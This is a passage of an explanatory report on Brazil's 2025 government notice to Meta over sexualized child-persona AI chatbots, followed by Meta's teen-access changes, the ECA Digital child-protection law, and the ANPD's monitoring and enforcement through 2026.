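Meta's Community Standards are a limited legal ground because they are conditions that Meta sets for its users. The AGU is not enforcing a contract of its own, and Meta can rewrite the rules, as it did with its hate-speech policy in January 2025. The standards are more valuable as evidence, because Meta would struggle to claim reasonable doubt about a chatbot that its own policy already prohibited, although a breach of policy is not necessarily a breach of law.

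The rules also mean that Meta faced little legal risk from the chatbots' creators if it complied. Encarnação describes a case in which Google closed an email account after detecting material related to the sexualization of children. The state court in Paraná held that Google had acted within its rights and owed no compensation, because the user had accepted terms that allowed the closure.

### Whether the notice cited consumer law

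Neither PPC Land nor Digital Policy Alert mentions consumer protection among the grounds or cites an article of the Consumer Defence Code. Accounts that include consumer protection may result from confusing the AGU's notice with the monitoring procedure that Senacon, the consumer secretariat, had opened against Meta in April over abuse images.

Under consumer law, the AGU would not have had to prove fault, because the code makes companies liable for defective services regardless of fault, whereas the STF expressly ruled out such liability under its new rules on user content. The AGU could have argued that the chatbot was a service Meta supplied and that it was unsafe for the teenagers using it, whoever wrote the persona. Encarnação notes that the STJ had already suggested that tolerating seriously harmful content after a notice could amount to a defective service. A consumer claim would be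 less useful for addressing adults' conversations with child personas, since the harm there is not mainly to the user. Senacon, the national consumer secretariat, was one of the signatories when Brazilian authorities acted together on Grok in January 2026.

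## Meta's response and what followed, to December 2026

The first international reports on the notice, including AFP's story in The Jakarta Post on 19 August 2025, carried no comment from Meta. PPC Land reported no public confirmation of compliance when the 72 hours ran out. Meta's only known answer on the Brazilian demand went to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to respond to allegations about their conduct.

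### Meta's statement

The Centre summarised the AGU's demand on its website and invited Meta to comment. In the extract the Centre published, Meta says its policies on AI characters prohibit content that sexualizes children and "sexual role play involving under 18 users". Meta also says it does not allow AIs to present as under 18 and removes "violating AIs that we identify". The extract ends with links to Meta's child exploitation standard and AI Studio policy.

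The Centre does not date the statement, but its page mentioned a response by 19 December 2025, so Meta replied at most four months after the notice.

The extract doesn't mention the three chatbots, the AGU, or anything Meta did because of the notice. Its rules cover both harms in principle, since one depends on the user's age and another on the character's apparent age. But the AGU had asked what measures Meta was taking, and the list of prohibitions doesn't show whether Meta checks a persona when a user creates it, tests how it talks, or waits for someone to complain.

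The words "that we identify" also limit the promise to the chatbots in this category that Meta found. The limit makes no difference to "Bebezinha" and the other two, because the AGU had already identified them by name and account.

The published text begins and ends with an ellipsis, so Meta may have written more to the Centre. It may also have sent the AGU a fuller letter.

### Whether the chatbots came down

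It is not publicly known whether Meta replied to the AGU or removed the three chatbots. There is also no known later test by Núcleo or anyone else, or any known AGU lawsuit over the chatbots. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case still listed only the notice, with the status "under investigation".

That silence is compatible with very different outcomes. Meta may have deleted the chatbots within hours and explained its safeguards in a letter that neither side published. It may equally have ignored the notice, and the AGU may have decided that three sets of screenshots were too little evidence for a lawsuit. The AGU's figure for compliance with its notices in 2025 is a total for the year, so it doesn't show whether Meta complied with this one.

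Searching Instagram for the three names now would reveal little about whether Meta complied, because the creators may have deleted the original chatbots themselves, or someone may have made a new one under an old name. A useful test would have had to search for other child personas too, and to do so soon after the deadline.

### Teenagers' access to AI characters

Meta's announced changes are much better documented, and nearly all concern which chatbots teenagers can use and what those chatbots will discuss. The first came at the end of August 2025, when Meta promised to update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns* attributes the overhaul to the Reuters report on Meta's internal rules.

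Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced new parental controls on 17 October in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). A parent would be able to switch off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see what topics the teenager discussed with them. Meta planned to start on Instagram early in 2026, in English, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but not in Brazil.

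In the same announcement, Meta said it already limited teenagers to a group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and not romance. If this worked in Brazil, a fourteen-year-old who had given a true birth date could no longer open a chatbot like "Safadinha". Meta did not say which countries had this limit. A related change made its AIs answer teenagers by a standard inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over, and Meta again listed the four English-speaking countries for it. The Brazilian chatbots had Portuguese names and presumably conversed in Portuguese, so a safeguard tuned on English might miss the suggestiveness of a word like "novinha".

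The broadest change followed on 23 January 2026, when Meta said it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally". The pause would take effect over the coming weeks and cover anyone who had given a teenager's birth date, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being younger, based on its age-prediction technology. Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant. Meta did not mention Brazil, but this was the first of the changes whose stated scope clearly included Brazilian users.

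Meta said it paused teen access because it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. The trial is a more likely reason for the timing than the Brazilian notice five months earlier, although Meta cited neither.

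Whatever Meta's motive, the pause addressed much of the AGU's complaint about users between 13 and 18. Meta relied on the ages it had on record and tried to catch teenagers who had lied about theirs by using age prediction. But the pause depends on those predictions being right, and Meta called it temporary, though its announcement gives no date for the new characters.

None of these measures restricted adults, who could still create characters and talk to them. If a character posed as a child, the safeguards were still the ban on AIs presenting as under 18 and Meta's ability to enforce it. Meta's announcements therefore contained no visible response to the AGU's first demand, which was to remove such chatbots regardless of who was using them.

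### ECA Digital

Brazil's Congress was meanwhile finishing a law that addresses many of the same issues. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill on digital services and children on 20 August 2025, two days after the AGU announced its notice, and the Senate passed it a week later. President Lula signed it on 17 September as Law 15.211, usually called ECA Digital. The notice probably had little effect on the bill's passage, since Felca's video had already pushed the bill up the agenda.

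A decree signed the same day made Brazil's data protection agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), the authority for the new law, according to a presentation by the agency's director-president, *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025). The ANPD describes itself as a regulatory agency linked to the Ministry of Justice. Unlike the AGU, it can therefore investigate and fine a company without first going to court.

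Congress had given companies a year to prepare, but the government cut this to six months, and the law took effect in March 2026. It was not yet in force when the AGU wrote to Meta, so the AGU had to rely on older, vaguer provisions.

ECA Digital applies to digital services aimed at minors or likely to be used by them, which plainly includes Instagram. Several of its duties bear on chatbots:

- Companies must take reasonable measures, starting at the design stage, to prevent and reduce minors' exposure to sexual exploitation and pornography.
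- A service offering material unsuitable for under-18s must verify age by a reliable method, and a birth date typed in by the user is not enough.
- Social media accounts of children under 16 must be linked to a parent's or guardian's account.
- Companies must remove content that violates children's rights once they receive a valid notification, without waiting for a court order.

The duty to verify age is the closest match to the AGU's complaint. If Meta offered sexual chatbots, it would have to keep out fourteen-year-olds, including any who claimed to be twenty.

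The removal duty fits this case less well. Article 29 allows the victim, the victim's representatives, the public prosecution service (Ministério Público), and organisations that defend children's rights to trigger it, but does not list the AGU. Resending the AGU's notice under the new law might therefore not oblige Meta to act under this article, whereas a letter from the Ministério Público would. The notification must also identify the specific material, so the AGU's demand about a whole category of chatbots faces the same difficulty as it did under the internet law.

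The law is also weaker on conversations between adults and child personas. It forbids companies from monetising or promoting content that eroticises children, but Meta could host a chatbot without doing either. Most of the other duties protect minors who use a service. A prosecutor could argue that a sexualized child character endangers teenagers on an app many of them use, but that argument would be much weaker if Meta had reliably blocked minors from accessing the character.

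Penalties start with a warning and rise to fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement. Courts can also suspend or ban a service, and for a company as large as Meta, suspension is a more serious threat than the fines.

In 2026, Decree 12.880 added detailed requirements for technology suppliers. They must have mechanisms against excessive or compulsive use and must not use manipulative practices that exploit children's cognitive vulnerabilities, according to Atlas Público's *Decreto institui Política Nacional de Proteção de Crianças e Adolescentes*. These rules could apply to a chatbot character that prompts a teenager to keep talking, even if the conversation never turns sexual. The government's text also lists protection from commercial exploitation among the policy's principles.

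Article 31 of the law requires transparency reports every six months, and in 2026 the ANPD's board received a proposal to publish preliminary guidance on them. The reports would be a natural place for Meta to describe its safeguards, as the AGU had asked it to do within 72 hours.

### The ANPD's monitoring and the talks with Meta

On 22 December 2025, the ANPD's board unanimously approved four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, which included protecting children online, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's data watchdog adds child protection to enforcement agenda*.

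On 21 August 2026 the agency began checking 22 services. MLex's *Brazil’s ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026) lists them, and four belong to Meta: Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp's public Channels feature, and Meta AI. Each company had ten business days to respond, so the earliest deadlines fell on 4 September. The list does not separately name AI Studio, whose characters presumably fall under Instagram or Meta AI, but it excludes one-to-one chats on WhatsApp.

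Accounts of the legal basis differ. MLex describes a check on compliance with ECA Digital, while Panho (2026), in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, refers to the rules of the Marco Civil, the 2014 internet law. Both are probably right, because an ANPD document on monitoring platforms cites ECA Digital and two decrees of 20 May 2026, one of which amended the regulations under the Marco Civil. The document also mentions new powers to regulate, inspect and sanction.

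Panho connects the monitoring to Discord, whose livestreams the ANPD had just suspended. Neither Panho nor MLex links it to the chatbot notice. The monitoring also covers services as different as LinkedIn and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which suggests a general inspection.

The agency soon showed that it would also impose large fines. On 25 August it published a R$153.7 million fine against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for mishandling minors' personal data, according to CADE Project's *Brazil’s Data Protection watchdog fines TikTok*. ByteDance also had to delete irregularly collected data and carry out a compliance plan, though it could appeal. The case did not concern chatbots, but Meta would have had reason to notice it.

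Three days later the ANPD said that Meta wanted to discuss protecting children in Brazil. The headline of Meio News' *ANPD diz que Meta busca discutir proteção infantil no Brasil* (2026) links the approach to a "defeat" in the United States, and the summary links it to a court settlement. This was probably the settlement with US states announced on 26 August and described in AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. Meta would pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, limit under-18s to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined unless a parent lifted the limit, and improve its age checks. The settlement came out of a 2023 lawsuit about compulsive use and children's data, and still needed a court's approval. AARP's account does not mention AI characters.

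The American settlement may not have been the only reason for the approach. Meta had received, or was about to receive, the ANPD's questions about four of its services. The Meio News summary does not mention the AGU's notice, and there is no sign that child-persona chatbots were on the agenda.

Meta was also lobbying on children's safety online more broadly. Melo (2026), in *Meta usa influenciadores para direcionar debate sobre proteção a crianças nas redes*, reported on an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. It found that Meta used sponsored events, commissioned opinion polls, and paid partnerships with influencers and organisations to promote its own child-safety tools and influence debate on new laws, in Brazil among other countries. In Brazil, Meta's message was that these tools are better than laws barring younger users. This is some reason for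 caution about the talks, since a company can use such a meeting to offer parental controls in place of stricter rules.

### Companion apps and AI-generated abuse images

On 25 September 2026 the Brazilian government turned to products much closer to the chatbots in the notice. *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores* (Franco, 2026) reported action over 13 apps that offer AI boyfriends and girlfriends, including Character.AI and Replika. An analysis of the apps had found sexualized content, failures in age verification and problems with data collection. The ANPD and Senacon, the consumer secretariat, both seem to have been involved.

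These are mainly complaints about minors using the apps. Neither Meta nor the 2025 notice appears in Franco's summary, so the only known connection is that the complaints concern a similar subject and came after the notice.

Character.AI announced in autumn 2025 that it would bar teenagers from its chatbots, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted, but about a year later it was among the apps the Brazilian government was pursuing over risks to minors. If the age-verification failures in the analysis included Character.AI's, they would show that a ban on teenagers achieves little when a service cannot tell which users are teenagers. Meta's pause also depends on working out a user's age.

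In late October the ANPD published a guide to who must comply with ECA Digital. *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) emphasizes that apps meant for adults are not exempt. A company therefore could not avoid the law just by labelling its romantic chatbots as adult products.

On 27 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that the ANPD, the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Police were inspecting platforms' safeguards against the creation of AI images of child sexual abuse. Such images are harmful even when no minor is using the service. Reports of child sexual exploitation were rising. The newspaper's summary does not connect the inspections to the AGU's notice.

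Of the actions in 2026, this one came closest to the AGU's objection to child personas, because it concerned what an AI system would produce for any user, including adults. It also had firmer legal support, because it concerned images rather than text. No Brazilian enforcement action known by early December 2026 was specifically about sexual conversations between adults and a chatbot posing as a child.
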